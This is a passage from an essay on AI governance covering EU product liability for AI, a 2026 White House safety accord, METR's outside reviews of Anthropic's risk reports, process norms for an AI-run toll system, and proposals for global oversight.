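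Liability gives companies another reason to look for problems. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* (LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues) compares it to a feedback loop that discourages dangerous products, and says that no such law exists for AI applications. That is no longer true in Europe, where a new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a lawsuit treating a chatbot app as a defective product could go ahead.

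The directive also partly answers the objection that many centres of authority blur responsibility. Perhaps nobody in a complex system has enough control and understanding to be morally responsible for an injury, but legal liability can be simpler. If several companies are liable for the same injury under the directive, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies must then divide the cost among themselves. Each company therefore has a good reason to keep records of what its agents did.

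But the directive protects only individuals, and mainly against injury and damage to property. A company that loses money because of a miscommunication between two agents has to rely on its contracts or on general law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

### Who reviews the companies

*Public Values in AI Governance* (2026) explains why governments find it hard to regulate AI with uniform rules fixed in advance. Most of the expertise is in private companies, whose engineers make many detailed design decisions, and developers, users and the people affected hold much of the information about AI's effects. Regulators therefore need a way to learn what the companies know.

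On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of these. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits with results that can't be compared.

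METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outside evaluator can achieve under different conditions. An earlier METR review (2026) found that a section of the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. For METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

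The evaluators had far more internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic did make redactions, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that these limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up in the company's research.

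Anthropic has also agreed to closer review. Six METR employees now have office space and access to internal systems much like that of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions to protect things like customer data.

Amodei compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies let it use their models for free.

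Gyges is right about authority, since a bank supervisor can give orders and the bank can't send the supervisor away. But the reviews suggest that access has some value even without authority, since METR published unwelcome findings while Anthropic still had a veto. However, a company could end the arrangement just when the findings matter most. A law could prevent this by making access compulsory and letting someone other than the company choose the evaluator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses the problem, because companies that sign it agree to outside evaluation of their riskiest models. But signing is also voluntary, and the code allows exceptions, for instance when a company can't find a qualified evaluator.

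### Turning process norms into requirements

The process norms that Belliger and Krieger propose could guide how people revise all these rules, but only if an outsider can tell whether an organisation follows them. Belliger and Krieger expect each use of AI to need its own version. For a city that lets an AI system set its road tolls, the five norms in Krieger's 2026 wording might become:

| Norm | Requirement | Evidence of a breach |
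|---|---|---|
| Take account of everyone affected | The city publishes a list of affected groups and what the tolls cost each of them | A group that pays more is missing from the list |
| Produce stakeholders | Drivers can object, and an official who can change the toll replies within 30 days | Objections go unanswered |
| Set priorities openly and revisably | Every pricing rule has a named owner and lapses after two years unless the council renews it | The system applies a rule that has lapsed |
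| Balance local and global concerns | The city measures traffic in neighbouring towns before and after each change | The city changed a toll without measuring |
| Separate powers | The system's supplier neither audits it nor decides complaints | The supplier pays or appoints the auditor |

The second requirement also matters for systems other than tolls. Kudina and van de Poel note that the fairness of an algorithm used to look for welfare fraud depends partly on whether citizens can object, supply more evidence and appeal to someone independent.

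The city would still need a substantive limit, such as a cap on what poor commuters pay, and someone to enforce the requirements. Krieger prefers bottom-up frameworks to "top-down, inflexible government regulation", but a driver can count on a reply within 30 days only if a court or higher authority can force the city to reply.

By this standard, the White House accord does best on separating powers, since it provides for outside auditors and independent board committees. It does worst on producing stakeholders, because although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, workers, users and other affected people did not sign the accord. The EU's AI Act has a more formal procedure, under which the European Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. After a serious incident, the wait for the next annual review may be too long, so it would make sense for an incident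 to trigger a review as well.

### Proposals for global governance

LaForge and colleagues apply complexity theory to the whole world. They want governance that can grow quickly after a surprise, follow risks at several levels, work across borders and keep power from concentrating. Their main proposals are:

- a neutral scientific observatory, perhaps a network of regional offices, which would assess risks and keep a database of incidents
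- hotlines and forums through which rival states can exchange information about dangers they share
- public computing centres and research institutes, on the scale of the particle physics laboratory CERN, so that a few companies don't control all the important research
- accountability in three layers, with disclosure at the bottom, voluntary standards and public pressure above it, and binding liability law on top

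They also warn governments never to give AI companies blanket immunity from lawsuits, because courts can work out the limits of liability case by case as the technology changes.

Complexity theory adds less to these proposals than the paper suggests. A diplomat could recommend hotlines, for example, without knowing about feedback loops. The theory does give a reason to prefer a network of offices to a single office, since harms that look trivial in one place may add up to serious harm across a society.

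Part of the observatory now exists. In 2025 the United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in 2026. The panel summarises research but can't inspect companies. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *From Moral Consensus to Design Code*, the G7 and G20 groups of large economies have produced principles without enforcement.

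### Slow talks and strong parties

Governance divided among many centres of authority may be too slow for AI. LaForge and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, it would grow about a million-fold during ten years of negotiations like those over European airspace. Rules for AI have already fallen behind. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow.

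Industry groups can sometimes move faster. McDermid and colleagues mention that mining companies, equipment makers and regional authorities wrote joint guidelines for autonomous machines in mines, which have no international regulator. But such guidelines are voluntary. European aviation suggests another way to cope with slow negotiations, which is to keep a strict rule in force until the parties agree on a better one. For AI, this could mean requiring approval before agents take certain irreversible actions while negotiators discuss when to allow them. Delay then mainly hurts those who want the rule relaxed, who are often the parties with the most power to speed up the negotiations.

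Powerful parties can also capture the institutions meant to restrain them. AI companies have more money and expertise than most of the governments they deal with, supply much of the evidence about their own products, and help draft the laws. Calvin objects to Anthropic's bill partly because it would override important state laws. If Congress passed such a bill, the companies would have fewer authorities to satisfy, so it would matter more if one of the remaining authorities was too lenient.

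The Boeing 737 MAX shows how several independent authorities can limit the damage from regulatory capture. The US regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and it let the aircraft keep flying after the first fatal crash, in October 2018. McDermid and colleagues suggest that this decision was a failure of regulation. After a second crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day. Many other countries followed, and the United States grounded it two days after China. The other countries didn't have to persuade the American regulator first, because each country controls its own airspace.

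A government can ban an AI model from its own market, but people elsewhere can still use the model to attack that country's computers or flood its citizens with false information. Independent authorities therefore protect a model's own users better than they protect against harm that crosses borders. To prevent cross-border harm, either the developer's home country must act or an agreement must give other countries some influence over what that country does.
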